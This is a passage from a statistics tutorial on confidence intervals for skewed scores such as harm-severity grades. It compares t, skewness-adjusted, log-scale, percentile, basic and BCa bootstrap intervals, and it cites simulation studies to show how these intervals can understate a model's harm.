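Severity grades and working times have no equivalent of the exact limits available for a yes-or-no rate, and evaluators usually apply the standard interval to them. They calculate the interval's centre and width from the same scores. When the scores have a long right tail, samples that put the centre too low also tend to make the interval too narrow.

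### Low means and small standard errors

The t interval for the severity test runs from −0.13 to 0.93. The negative lower end matters little, since evaluators can raise it to 0. The upper end is the problem, because it depends heavily on the one response graded 10. If that response had been harmless, the mean would have been 0.15 instead of 0.40, the standard error 0.09 instead of 0.26, and the interval −0.04 to 0.34. That interval is about a third as wide and lies entirely below the original mean.

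Losing the extreme item affects the interval's accuracy more than gaining it does. With the 10 in the sample, a true mean of 0.15 would be 0.95 standard errors from the observed mean, well inside the interval. Without it, a true mean of 0.40 would be 2.7 standard errors away, well outside.

Suppose the population has the same distribution as the severity test: 90% of prompts score 0, and the scores 1, 2, 3 and 10 each have a probability of 2.5%, so the true mean is 0.4. A sample of 40 prompts has a 36% chance (0.975⁴⁰) of including no 10, and 69% of those samples give a t interval that ends below 0.4. Samples with at least one 10 almost always give an interval that contains 0.4. An exact calculation gives overall coverage of 75% instead of 95%, with the interval too low in 25% of evaluations and too high in about 0.1%.

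The link between the mean and the standard deviation has a simple large-sample formula, which Zhang, in *Covariance of Sample Mean and Sample Standard Deviation*, derives:

correlation = skewness / √(excess kurtosis + 2)

*Excess kurtosis* is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and large when a few extreme scores account for most of the spread. The same formula gives the large-sample correlation between the mean and the variance.

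For normal scores the skewness is 0, so the correlation is 0. A sample with a low mean is then no more likely than any other to have a small standard deviation, and Student's t distribution relies on this. Exponential scores have a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6, so the correlation is 2/√8, or 0.71. With the severity test's skewness and kurtosis, it is 0.96. For yes-or-no scores with a rate below 50%, it is exactly 1, which is why the Wald interval is shortest when the observed rate is lowest.

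The correlation between the sample mean and the sample variance does not weaken as the sample grows. Shanmugam (2008), in *Correlation between the Sample Mean and Sample Variance*, gives a finite-sample formula under which the correlation for exponential scores is already 0.70 with ten items and rises slightly towards 0.71. Shanmugam comments that the correlation weakens with sample size, but the formula implies the opposite. More items still help because the standard deviation varies less from sample to sample, which makes the errors in the interval's width smaller.

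The correlation is a poor predictor of how badly an interval will do. Lognormal scores are scores whose logarithms have a normal distribution. When the variance of the logarithms is 1, the skewness is 6.2, but the excess kurtosis is 111, so the correlation is only 0.58. The t interval still does worse on these scores than on exponential ones.

### Misses on one side

Gregoire and Schabenberger (1999), in *Sampling-Skewed Biological Populations*, isolated this mechanism with real data. They used wood volumes from four populations of 139 to 400 trees each, with skewness between 1.5 and 1.9. From each population they drew 25,000 samples of 40 trees, calculated an interval for the total volume from each sample, and recorded whether the intervals that missed were too low or too high. A total is the mean multiplied by a known number of trees, so the results hold for means too.

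The 95% t intervals covered the true mean in 93.2% to 93.7% of samples, close to the intended rate, but they missed more often on one side. They were entirely below the mean in 5.2% to 6.1% of samples and entirely above it in 0.8% to 1.1%, whereas a balanced interval would have had 2.5% on each side. The correlation between the estimate and its standard error was 0.75 to 0.79.

Two comparisons point to that correlation as the cause. When Gregoire and Schabenberger replaced the estimated standard error with the true one, which they could calculate because they had measured every tree, the imbalance shrank and reversed. Those intervals were too low in at most 2.0% of samples and too high in about 3%. When they instead made the populations symmetrical, the t intervals missed about equally often on each side in three of the four populations. The excess of low misses therefore comes from estimating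 the standard error from the same skewed sample, not from the skewness of the mean itself.

For harm scores, an interval that lies entirely below the true mean understates harm. If graders scored harmlessness instead, most responses would get 10 and a few would get 0, so the long tail would be on the left. The interval would then tend to be too high, which would also make the model look safer than it is. For capability scores with a long right tail, the usual error is to understate what the model can do.

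An accurate interval has to extend further towards the long tail. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) illustrates this with a distribution that matches the mean of nine exponential scores. A correct 90% interval extends 1.13 standard errors below the estimate and 2.75 above it, whereas the standard interval extends 1.64 in each direction. The correct interval extends further up because a sample with too few high scores underestimates the mean and also tends to have a small standard error. A sample with too many high scores overestimates the mean, but its standard error is already large, so its interval extends far enough down without a larger multiplier.

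### Errors that cancel in the total

The distribution of the t statistic shows how large the imbalance is. The statistic is

t = (x̄ − μ) / (s/√n)

where μ is the true mean. The interval is too low when t is below about −1.96 and too high when t is above about 1.96. With positively skewed scores, the sample mean has a skewness of γ/√n, where γ is the skewness of the scores. The t statistic is twice as skewed in the opposite direction, because a large score raises the denominator more than the numerator. For large samples, Hesterberg gives the approximation

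P(t ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + [γ/(6√n)] × (2x² + 1) × φ(x)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Setting x to −1.96 and then to 1.96 gives the two probabilities of a miss for a 95% interval:

too low: 2.5% + 8.5% × γ/√n

too high: 2.5% − 8.5% × γ/√n

The error on each side shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many items. To this order of approximation, skewness moves probability from one tail to the other, so the two errors cancel and the total stays at 5%. The total still has a smaller error that shrinks like 1/n, so four times as many items divide it by four.

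Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, derives this remaining error for the t interval. For a nominal level of 95%, it is

coverage − 95% ≈ (0.117/n) × (0.14 × excess kurtosis − 2.12 × γ²)

The corresponding formula for an interval that uses the normal multiple and divides by n in the standard deviation has an extra −3.35 inside the second bracket. With 40 items, that term lowers coverage by one percentage point. Student's t removes the term but does not change the part that depends on skewness.

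For 100 exponential scores, the formula predicts a coverage of 94.1%, less than a point below the nominal 95%. The one-sided approximation predicts that 4.2% of intervals will be too low and 0.8% too high. A simulation that reports only total coverage would make this interval look almost perfect, although it falls entirely below the true mean about five times as often as it falls entirely above it. Most safety claims concern one side. A developer who says that mean severity is below 1 relies only on the upper end of the interval, which is predicted to be too low 4.2% of the time, and the rarity of errors in the other direction does not make up for this.

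These are approximations for large samples, and they assume that scores vary more or less continuously. When scores are whole-number grades with one isolated high value, intervals can miss far more often than the formulas predict. For the population modelled on the severity test, the one-sided formula predicts that 9% of intervals will be too low, but the exact figure is 25%.

### How many items are enough

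Many textbooks treat 30 observations as enough for the standard interval. The rule takes no account of skewness, and simulations show that it fails when skewness is large. Zhou and Dinh (2004), in *Nonparametric Confidence Intervals for the One- and Two-Sample Problems*, measured the coverage of nominal 95% t intervals for the mean of lognormal scores, with 10,000 simulated samples for each setting:

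| Variance of the logarithms | True skewness | 25 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 91.9% | 93.7% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 88.2% | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 23.7 | 79.3% | 87.5% | 91.2% |

Some readers would accept the t interval's coverage with 25 items when skewness is mildest, but when it is strongest, the interval still misses the true mean almost twice as often as it should, even with 500 items.

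Rules that allow for skewness make the required sample size proportional to γ². William Cochran's textbook on sampling, which Gregoire and Schabenberger cite, recommended more than 25γ² items. Dennis Boos and Jacqueline Hughes-Oliver proposed a similar rule in 2000 on the basis of simulations. As Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, reports it, a two-sided coverage of at least 94% requires

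n ≥ (5.66 × γ)²

which is about 32γ². The closeness of the two rules is no accident. If the kurtosis term in the coverage formula is left out, a shortfall of one percentage point corresponds to n = 25γ².

Hesterberg uses a stricter criterion, which requires the probability of a miss on each side to be within a tenth of its nominal 2.5%, or between 2.25% and 2.75%. Setting the error in each side's miss probability to 0.25 percentage points gives a sample size n of about 1,144γ², where γ is the skewness of the scores. For exponential scores, this formula gives 4,578 items, while the requirement found by simulation was 4,815.

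| Rule | Exponential scores (γ = 2) | Severity test (γ = 5.1) | Lognormal scores (γ = 6.2) | Yes-or-no scores, 2% rate (γ = 6.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook rule | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cochran | 100 | 660 | 960 | 1,200 |
| Boos and Hughes-Oliver | 128 | 840 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Hesterberg's one-sided formula | 4,578 | 30,000 | 44,000 | 54,000 |

The last two rows differ so much because they limit different errors. Boos and Hughes-Oliver allow an error of one percentage point in the total, where the errors on the two sides largely cancel. Hesterberg allows a quarter of a percentage point on each side, where errors can't cancel and shrink only like 1/√n. With 128 exponential scores, the t interval meets the criterion for total error, but roughly 4% of intervals are too low and 1% too high. Gregoire and Schabenberger found the same pattern when they applied Cochran's rule to one of their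 tree populations. With 56 trees, coverage rose to 94%, but intervals were still too low four times as often as they were too high.

Hesterberg's criterion is the right one for a claim that harm is below a stated level, though few evaluations could meet it. Even large data sets can fail to meet it. Hesterberg estimated that a 95% t interval for the mean of 1,664 Verizon telephone repair times would be too low 3.5% of the time. Bringing that figure within a tenth of the intended 2.5% would take about 16 times as many repairs. A study by Ron Kohavi and colleagues, which Owen cites, reports that some online commerce data need 114,000 observations even under the looser rule of Boos and Hughes-Oliver.

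For yes-or-no scores, the table's figures are only a rough guide because coverage also jumps as the sample size changes. The exact limits described earlier are a better choice than the standard interval at any of these sample sizes.

All the rules depend on γ, which evaluators don't know. A small sample's skewness usually understates γ, and with n items it cannot exceed (n − 2)/√(n − 1), however long the population's tail. For 40 items the maximum is 6.1, so the severity test's skewness of 5.1 is already close to it. In Zhou and Dinh's most skewed setting, the true skewness was 23.7, but their figures for samples of 25 imply an estimate of only about 2.7.

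Estimated skewness is most understated in samples that contain no extreme items, which is where the understatement matters most. Without the response graded 10, the severity test's skewness falls from 5.1 to 4.0, and the Boos and Hughes-Oliver rule requires about 510 prompts instead of 840. Zhou and Dinh suggest treating the t interval as inadequate if the estimated skewness divided by √n exceeds 0.3. For the severity test, this ratio is 0.81, or 0.63 without the 10. A high ratio is good evidence that the t interval is unreliable, but a low one may only mean that the sample contains no extreme items.

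### Johnson's skewness-adjusted t

Norman Johnson proposed in 1978 to correct the t statistic with the sample's own skewness. The adjusted statistic is

t₁ = t + κ(2t² + 1), where κ = γ̂/(6√n)

and γ̂ is the estimated skewness. The correction cancels the leading error in the distribution of t. Hesterberg derives a simple interval from it:

x̄ + (s/√n) × [κ(1 + 2t*²) ± t*]

Here t* is the usual multiple from Student's t distribution. The interval is as wide as the standard one but is shifted towards the long tail. For the severity test, κ is 0.135 and the shift is 0.33 points on the grading scale, so the interval becomes 0.19 to 1.26. In the version without the 10, it runs from 0.05 to 0.42 and just contains 0.40, which the t interval missed.

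Studies disagree about how much the adjustment helps. In Hesterberg's simulations, it met the one-sided criterion with 220 exponential scores instead of 4,815. Gregoire and Schabenberger found that it made a negligible difference, because they tested the interval from Johnson's original paper, which leaves out the 2t*² term and so shifts the centre by only κ standard errors. At the 95% level, this shift is about a ninth of Hesterberg's. Evaluators who use "Johnson's interval" should check which version their software calculates.

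The adjustment can also fail when a small sample is very skewed. The lower end of Hesterberg's interval falls as t* rises until t* reaches 1/(4κ), then rises again. In the severity test this turning point is 1.85, below the t* of 2.02 for 95% confidence. The 99% interval would therefore start at 0.24, higher than the 95% interval's 0.19, although greater confidence should never raise the lower limit. Hesterberg suggests holding the limit constant beyond the turning point.

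Peter Hall solved the problem in 1992 by adding a cubic term to the adjusted statistic so that it always increases with t. In Zhou and Dinh's simulations with 25 lognormal scores and a log variance of 2, this version raised coverage from 79.3% to 89.1% but made the average interval 83% longer. The remaining shortfall is unsurprising, since the correction depends on a skewness estimate that is far too low.

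### Taking logarithms

Another common response to skewed scores is to take their logarithms, calculate a t interval for their mean, and convert the two ends back. The logarithms are often more symmetrical than the scores, but the converted interval estimates the *geometric mean* rather than the ordinary mean. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores, and it is lower than the ordinary mean unless all the scores are equal.

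In the earlier example of 20 tasks, where one task accounts for most of the time saved, the mean saving is 57.5 minutes but the geometric mean is 12.6 minutes. The interval calculated from the logarithms runs from 7.8 to 20.3 minutes, so it does not contain the sample mean. Someone who wants the total time saved over many tasks needs the ordinary mean, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of tasks. The same is true of total harm over many responses.

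If the scores are lognormal, analysts can recover their mean by adding half the variance of the logarithms to the mean of the logarithms and then exponentiating. This correction relies on the lognormal shape, and for exponential scores it overstates the mean by 28% even with unlimited data.

The method doesn't work for most severity scores, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined and 36 of the 40 responses in the severity test scored 0. Some analysts add a small constant to every score and subtract it at the end, but the result then depends heavily on the constant. The actual mean for the severity test is 0.40, but adding 1 gives an estimate of 0.15, adding 0.1 gives 0.04, and adding 0.01 gives 0.008.

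Evaluators can instead take the logarithm of the mean. This keeps the estimand and works with zeros, provided that at least one score is positive. The standard error of log x̄ is approximately the standard error of x̄ divided by x̄, so the interval for the severity test is

0.40 × exp(± 2.02 × 0.263/0.40)

or 0.11 to 1.51. It stays above 0 and extends further towards the long tail, as it should. The choice of scale gives the analyst some freedom, however. Hesterberg gives the example of a medical study in which people with high blood pressure had 2.1 times the rate of cardiovascular disease. On the ordinary scale, the interval for this ratio was 0.89 to 3.31, which is compatible with no difference. On the logarithmic scale, the same data gave 1.25 to 3.51, which is not. Evaluators should therefore choose the scale before they see the scores.

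## Percentile and bias-corrected bootstrap intervals for a mean

The formula corrections for skewness all depend on a single estimate, the sample skewness. A bootstrap uses the whole shape of the sample and needs no formula for the standard error, so people tend to use it when samples are small and skewed. Hesterberg considers this backward, because the simplest bootstrap interval performs worst in small samples.

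### What resampling does to the severity test

The severity test has only five distinct scores, so the binomial and multinomial formulas give the exact distribution of its resample means. Each of the 40 draws in a resample has a 1 in 40 chance of picking the response graded 10, so 36% of resamples omit that response, 37% include it once, 19% twice and 8% three or more times. Each copy adds about a quarter of a point to the mean, so the resample means form overlapping clumps around 0.15, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.89 for zero, one, two and three copies.

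The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of this distribution, 0.025, to the 97.5th, 1.00. It improves on the t interval, which ran from −0.13 to 0.93, by excluding impossible negative values and extending further towards the long tail.

The upper end of the percentile interval still depends on the single extreme response. If that response had been harmless, the interval would run from 0 to 0.35. It would then exclude 0.40, the true mean of the population modelled on the severity test, as does the t interval of −0.04 to 0.34. Resampling only reuses observed scores, so no resample mean can exceed the highest of them, and a sample whose worst grade is 3 provides no evidence that a 10 is possible.

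### Why the percentile interval is too narrow

Even with symmetrical scores, the percentile interval is too short when there are few items. One reason is that the bootstrap samples from the observed scores as if they were the whole population, so their variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by n, whereas the usual estimate s² divides by n − 1. The bootstrap's standard error is therefore smaller than the usual s/√n. The ratio between them is √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.949 for ten items.

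The other reason is that the percentile interval does not account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. With ten items, Student's t interval accounts for it by extending 2.26 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. When the resample means are roughly normal, the middle 95% of them extends only 1.96 bootstrap standard errors each way, which narrows the interval by a factor of 1.96/2.26, or 0.866. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.82, so with ten items the percentile interval is about 18% narrower than the t interval.

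Hesterberg calculated what this costs when the scores are normal and skewness plays no part:

| Items | Width relative to Student's t | Misses on each side | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 82% | 4.8% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 91% | 3.6% | 92.8% |
| 40 | 96% | 3.0% | 94.0% |
| 80 | 98% | 2.8% | 94.4% |

The real percentile interval does slightly worse than this because a small sample from a symmetrical population is usually somewhat skewed by chance, and the interval reflects that skew.

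Hesterberg's *expanded percentile interval* corrects for narrowness by using percentiles further out in the tails. With ten items it uses the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, and with 40 items the 2.03rd and 97.97th. For normal scores, it is about as wide as the t interval. It does little for the severity test, where the upper end moves from 1.00 to 1.025, because at 40 items narrowness is a minor problem compared with skewness.

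The loss of width can be much larger when evaluators resample within categories, because the divisor then depends on the number of items in each category rather than the total. Hesterberg taught a course for a British government department whose welfare fraud survey had two people in each stratum. Resampling within those strata multiplies the standard error by √(1/2), making it 29% too small, however many strata there are. A benchmark with many categories of two or three questions has the same problem.

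### A third of the skewness correction

The percentile interval does extend further towards the long tail, but not far enough. If γ̂ is the sample skewness and κ = γ̂/(6√n), as in Johnson's adjustment, then the ends of a percentile interval for a mean are approximately

x̄ + (s/√n) × [κ(z² − 1) ± z]

With z = 1.96, the percentile interval shifts towards the long tail by 2.84κ standard errors. The skewness-adjusted t interval, which removes the leading error, shifts by κ(2z² + 1), or 8.68κ, standard errors. The percentile interval therefore makes about a third of the necessary correction.

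The bootstrap reproduces the sample mean's skew towards the long tail, but it does not account for the link between the mean and its standard error. In Hesterberg's example of nine exponential scores, a correct 90% interval extends 1.13 standard errors below the estimate and 2.75 above it. The middle 90% of resample means extends 1.43 standard errors below and 1.81 above.

A partial correction is still better than none in larger samples. In Hesterberg's simulations with exponential scores, the t interval was more accurate up to 34 items because the percentile interval's narrowness outweighed its better shape. The percentile interval was more accurate in larger samples. For the Verizon repair times, Hesterberg's estimates imply that the percentile interval would be too low 3.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the t interval.

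With the percentile interval, the analyst also does not have to choose between the ordinary and logarithmic scales. For the ratio of disease rates in the blood-pressure study, the interval is 1.31 to 3.70 whether it is computed directly or computed on the logarithmic scale and converted back, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the resampled ratios.

### The basic interval and its wrong turn

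The percentile interval has no obvious justification. It treats percentiles of the resample means as limits for the true mean, although the resample means centre on the sample mean. The *basic bootstrap*, also called the reverse percentile interval, starts from an argument that seems more logical. It assumes that the sample mean errs around the true mean in the same way that resample means err around the sample mean. If the 97.5th percentile of the resample means is 0.6 above the sample mean, then the sample mean could be 0.6 above the true mean, so the lower limit should be 0.6 below the sample mean. In general the interval is

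2x̄ − q₉₇.₅ to 2x̄ − q₂.₅

where q₂.₅ and q₉₇.₅ are the two percentiles of the resample means. For the severity test it runs from −0.20 to 0.775.

This is the percentile interval reflected around the sample mean, so its longer side points away from the long tail. The argument fails because the size and shape of the error depend on the true mean. A population with a higher mean severity would probably contain more 10s, and its sample means would vary more. The resamples show how much sample means vary when the true mean is 0.40, but the upper limit depends on how much they vary when the true mean is higher.

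Each interval's shift, combined with the large-sample formula from the previous section, gives the probability that a 95% interval lies entirely below the true mean. The last column shows how many exponential scores each method needed in Hesterberg's simulations for the miss rate on each side to be between 2.25% and 2.75%.

| Interval | Shift towards the long tail | Probability of being too low | Exponential scores needed |
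|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −2.84κ | 2.5% + 11.2% × γ/√n | over 8,000 |
| Student's t | 0 | 2.5% + 8.5% × γ/√n | 4,815 |
| Percentile | 2.84κ | 2.5% + 5.7% × γ/√n | 2,383 |

The shifts are in standard errors. The basic interval corrects for skewness in the wrong direction, which makes it worse than the t interval, which doesn't correct for skewness. The basic interval is also as narrow as the percentile interval.

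The basic interval's reflection subtracts a statistic's bias when that bias is constant. The sample mean is unbiased, so evaluators gain nothing from the basic interval here.

### What more resamples can fix

Increasing the number of resamples, B, only makes the estimated percentiles more precise. As B grows, the upper end of the severity test's percentile interval settles at 1.00, whether or not 1.00 is a good upper limit for the true mean.

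Too few resamples add a needless source of disagreement. Two people who analyse the same scores may get different intervals, and one may cross a threshold while the other does not. Hesterberg therefore asks for enough resamples that the estimated tail probability is, with 95% confidence, within a tenth of its intended value p. The requirement is

B ≥ (1.96/0.1)² × (1 − p)/p

For a percentile interval, p is 2.5%, which gives about 15,000 resamples. Hesterberg suggests 10,000 for routine work, and more when a result is close to a threshold. The number required grows quickly as p gets smaller, so intervals that use percentiles further out in the tail need more resamples.

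### How BCa chooses its percentiles

Bradley Efron published the *bias-corrected and accelerated* interval, or BCa, in 1987. It uses the same resample means as the percentile bootstrap but takes different percentiles from them. The bias constant z₀ and the acceleration a determine which percentiles it takes.

The method assumes that some increasing function g converts the statistic to a scale on which its errors are nearly normal. If φ is the true value on that scale and φ̂ is the estimate, the assumption is

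φ̂ = φ + (1 + aφ) × (Z − z₀)

where Z has a standard normal distribution. The constant z₀ allows the estimate to fall below the true value more or less than half the time. The constant a allows the standard error to change with the true value, which is the feature of skewed scores that the basic interval ignores. The choice of percentiles then follows in three steps.

1. In the bootstrap, the sample estimate takes the place of the true value. A resampled estimate falls at or below it when Z ≤ z₀, which has probability Φ(z₀). The share of resampled estimates at or below the sample estimate therefore gives z₀.
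2. The upper limit is the true value at which an estimate as low as the observed one, or lower, has a probability of 2.5%. At that value Z = −1.96. Writing w for z₀ + 1.96 and solving the equation for φ gives an upper limit of φ̂ + (1 + aφ̂) × w/(1 − aw).
3. The resampled estimates follow the same equation with φ̂ in place of φ, so the share of them below this upper limit is Φ(z₀ + w/(1 − aw)).

The upper end of the BCa interval is therefore the resample percentile

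α₂ = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.96)) )

and the same steps with −1.96 give the lower one:

α₁ = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

The formulas don't contain the function g, so analysts never need to find it. Because g is increasing, it preserves order, so a percentile on one scale is the same percentile on the other. If z₀ and a are both 0, the formulas give 2.5% and 97.5%, and the BCa interval is the same as the percentile interval.

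The acceleration comes from the *jackknife*, which recalculates the statistic n times, leaving out one item each time. If θ̂₍ᵢ₎ is the result without item i and θ̄ is the average of these results, then

a = Σ(θ̄ − θ̂₍ᵢ₎)³ / ( 6 × [Σ(θ̄ − θ̂₍ᵢ₎)²]^(3/2) )

Leaving out item i lowers the mean by (xᵢ − x̄)/(n − 1). The factor n − 1 cancels in the acceleration a, which reduces to γ̂/(6√n), the κ of Johnson's adjustment. For scores that vary roughly continuously, the bias correction z₀ is also approximately κ, because a positively skewed distribution of means has slightly more than half its probability below its mean.

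BCa improves on the percentile interval because these two values move each endpoint, to a first approximation, a further κ(z² + 2) standard errors towards the long tail. The percentile interval already includes a shift of κ(z² − 1), so the total is the full correction, κ(2z² + 1).

### BCa on the severity test

Leaving out one of the 36 zeros raises the mean from 0.40 to 0.41, while leaving out the score of 10 lowers it to 0.15. The acceleration formula gives a = 0.135. If z₀ is also 0.135, BCa uses the 9.2nd and 99.89th percentiles of the resample means instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, and the interval is 0.075 to 1.45.

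The table compares it with the other intervals, for the severity test and for the version in which the response graded 10 was harmless. The population modelled on the test has a true mean of 0.40.

| Interval | Severity test | Without the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.20 to 0.78 | −0.05 to 0.30 |
| Student's t | −0.13 to 0.93 | −0.04 to 0.34 |
| Percentile | 0.03 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.35 |
| Skewness-adjusted t | 0.19 to 1.26 | 0.05 to 0.42 |
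| BCa | 0.08 to 1.45 | 0.03 to 0.45 |

Only the last two intervals contain 0.40 when the 10 is missing. The remaining scores of 1, 2 and 3 among 37 zeros are still strongly skewed, so these two methods extend the interval well above the sample mean. They could not do this with a sample of 40 zeros, which has no variation.

The 99.89th percentile is hard to locate by simulation. With 1,000 resamples, only about one mean lies above it, so the upper end of the interval depends on the one or two largest results. With 10,000 resamples, about 11 means lie above it, and the upper end can still vary from about 1.38 to 1.55 between runs. Hesterberg's formula, with p = 0.11%, requires about 340,000 resamples. A computer can produce that many means of 40 scores in seconds, but the analyst has to change the software's default number of resamples.

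#### Tied scores

Whole-number grades also make z₀ ambiguous, because many resamples have the same mean as the sample. *Bootstrap confidence intervals* (Justus, Rodrigues and Sousa, 2024) counts only the resampled estimates strictly below the sample estimate, while *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) also counts those equal to it. The two rules give the same result for continuous scores, where ties almost never occur.

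In the severity test, 53.9% of resample means are below 0.40 and another 4.3% equal it. Counting only the means below 0.40 gives z₀ = 0.10 and an upper limit of 1.40. Including the ties gives z₀ = 0.21 and an upper limit of 1.55. The z₀ of 0.135 used above lies between these two values.

The ambiguity is much worse for yes-or-no scores. In the refusal test, 36% of resamples contain no harmful output and 37% contain exactly one, the same number as the original sample. Counting only the resamples below the sample rate gives z₀ = −0.35 and an upper limit of 6%, the same as the ordinary percentile interval. Also counting the ties gives z₀ = 0.63 and a percentile so extreme that the software returns roughly the largest of its 10,000 resampled rates, usually 12% or 14%. A convention that few users know about can therefore double the upper limit. This is another reason to use the exact binomial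 limits for such scores.

### What second-order accuracy promises

An interval is *first-order accurate* if its error on each side shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and *second-order accurate* if it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The t, percentile and basic intervals are first-order accurate. BCa is second-order accurate because it removes the part of the error proportional to γ/√n. Quadrupling the number of items eventually cuts the error on each side to about a quarter for a BCa interval, but only to about half for a t interval.

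These statements describe how fast errors shrink as n grows, but not how large the errors are at any particular n. Errors of 10/n and 0.1/n are both second-order, but at 20 items the first is 50 percentage points and the second is half a point. Hesterberg warns that a first-order interval can be better in small samples if it handles the smaller effects well.

With 20 items, BCa has two such weaknesses. One is that its formula does not correct for the narrowness of the bootstrap distribution. If the scores happen to be symmetrical, z₀ and a are near 0, and BCa has about the same coverage as the percentile interval, roughly 93%. Hesterberg notes that software could add the expansion described earlier to BCa, and planned to make this the default in the R package *resample*.

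The second weakness is that the correction relies on the skewness of the sample. Because of the ceiling on sample skewness, a cannot exceed

(n − 2) / (6√(n(n − 1)))

which is always below 1/6. The severity test's 0.135 is already near this ceiling. A population with a skewness of 5 and one with a skewness of 50 can produce samples with nearly the same a, although the second needs a much larger correction.

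### A large test on medical-imaging scores

André and colleagues started from the results of real models. Most simulation studies of intervals draw scores from textbook distributions such as the exponential, and real evaluation scores may behave differently. The study used 12 *segmentation* tasks, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour in a scan, and 12 classification tasks. There were 19 trained models for each kind of task, which gave 456 model-task pairs.

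The results for means come from the 228 segmentation pairs, where every scan has its own score. The best-known of these scores is the *Dice score*, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The procedure for each pair was as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the model's actual scores on the task, and treat this curve as the true distribution.
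2. Draw 10,000 samples from it at each of nine sizes, from 10 to 250 scans.
3. Calculate an interval from each sample by each method, with 9,999 resamples for the bootstraps.
4. Count the share of intervals that contain the true mean.

The fitted curve makes the true mean known without assuming a standard distribution. Avoiding that assumption was justified, because statistical tests rejected a normal distribution for 54% of the sets of Dice scores and an exponential distribution for 98%. André and colleagues also repeated the study with other ways of smoothing the curve, and their conclusions held.

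With ten scans, the median coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the mean Dice score was 92.5% for Student's t and between 88% and 89% for the three bootstrap intervals. The t interval had higher coverage because it was wider, as the narrowness calculation predicts. BCa matched its coverage by about 50 scans, and for some scores by 25. The percentile interval's coverage was slightly lower.

BCa had significantly better coverage than the percentile interval for the mean of each of the nine segmentation scores at every sample size, though the gap quickly became small as the sample size grew. The basic interval usually had the worst coverage. It was shifted from the percentile interval by an average of only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this lowered coverage by about two percentage points.

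#### Skewness and the speed of convergence

For a typical pair, the percentile interval needed about 25 scans to reach 92.5% coverage for the mean Dice score, but about 75 for the average distance between the two outlines. For the hardest quarter of pairs, it needed about 125 scans for that distance. Distances have no upper limit, so a few badly misplaced outlines can produce a long right tail.

André and colleagues measured this difference by fitting the equation

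coverage = 95% + β/n

to each pair's results. A large negative β means that coverage approaches 95% slowly. They then compared β with the skewness of the scores, allowing for the fact that results from the same task and type of score are related. Skewness explained about 48% of the variance in β, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.69. That agrees with the theory, in which skewness is a leading cause of the error but not the only one. Kurtosis also enters the formula, and the fitted line is itself an approximation at ten scans.

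The pairs with the worst coverage for the mean Dice score had outliers, which a small sample can miss or over-represent. The response graded 10 causes the same problem in the severity test.

#### From Dice scores to severity grades

The coverage figures for Dice scores do not carry over directly to safety scores. Dice scores are nearly continuous, whereas 90% of the grades in the severity test are exactly 0. A bounded scale also restricts how skewed scores can be. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean μ, skewness cannot exceed the larger of μ and 1 − μ, divided by the standard deviation. At the median standard deviation of the Dice scores, 0.22, this limit is below 4.5. The severity test, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.16 and a skewness of 5.1, close to its limit of 5.9.

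The fitted curves also cannot include a kind of failure absent from the original test set. André and colleagues acknowledge that they measured coverage against a model of the population, not the population itself. This may matter little for Dice scores, since a total failure is a score near 0 and many test sets contain one. But for severity grades, the scores missing from the data may be the ones that determine the true mean.

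One of the classification cases is much closer to the refusal test. In one set of skin images, 98% belonged to a single class, and several models had an accuracy of about 98%. With 50 images, the percentile interval's coverage for seven of those models was between 57% and 69%. The refusal test has the same proportions, and the interval's exact coverage there was 63.5% at a true rate of 2%. Median coverage across many tasks can therefore look reassuring even when coverage is very poor for the kind of score that safety evaluations produce.

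### Two verdicts on BCa

André and colleagues judge BCa favourably for means, especially with small samples and skewed scores, though it fails badly for medians. Owen, in the paper on bootstrap t intervals cited earlier, rejects BCa for the mean of a small sample because its intervals contain the true mean far too rarely. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

Sample size explains much of the difference. Owen considers very small samples, and at the smallest size in the imaging study BCa also did poorly, covering the true mean at most 89% of the time. The favourable results start at 25 to 50 scans, where BCa intervals are largely no longer too narrow and the correction for skewness still helps.

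The studies also compare BCa with different methods. For means, André and colleagues compared it mainly with the t, percentile and basic intervals, which correct for skewness only partly or not at all. They did not test the bootstrap t, which estimates the multiplier from the data and is the method Owen sets out to improve. Justus and colleagues did, in simulations with 10, 20 and 100 observations from five distributions, one of them exponential. The bootstrap t had the best coverage of the five bootstrap methods they compared, including BCa. So even if BCa is the best of the intervals commonly available in software, it may not be the best bootstrap interval for a mean.

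The imaging study may understate one advantage of BCa. The main purpose of BCa is to correct the t interval's tendency to miss on one side, but the study counted only how often intervals contained the true mean, not on which side they missed.

Evaluators often use their software's default method. The bootstrap function in SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, returns a BCa interval from 9,999 resamples unless the user specifies otherwise. For the mean of 50 or more moderately skewed scores, that default is reasonable, and better than the percentile interval. With 10 or 20 items, a 95% BCa interval is likely to cover the true mean less than 95% of the time, even if the scores are well behaved. For scores like those in the severity test, the BCa upper limit of 1.45 is more prudent to report than the t interval's 0.93. Evaluators who report it should describe it as approximate,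 use several hundred thousand resamples, and state how the software counts ties.

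## Bootstrap t intervals

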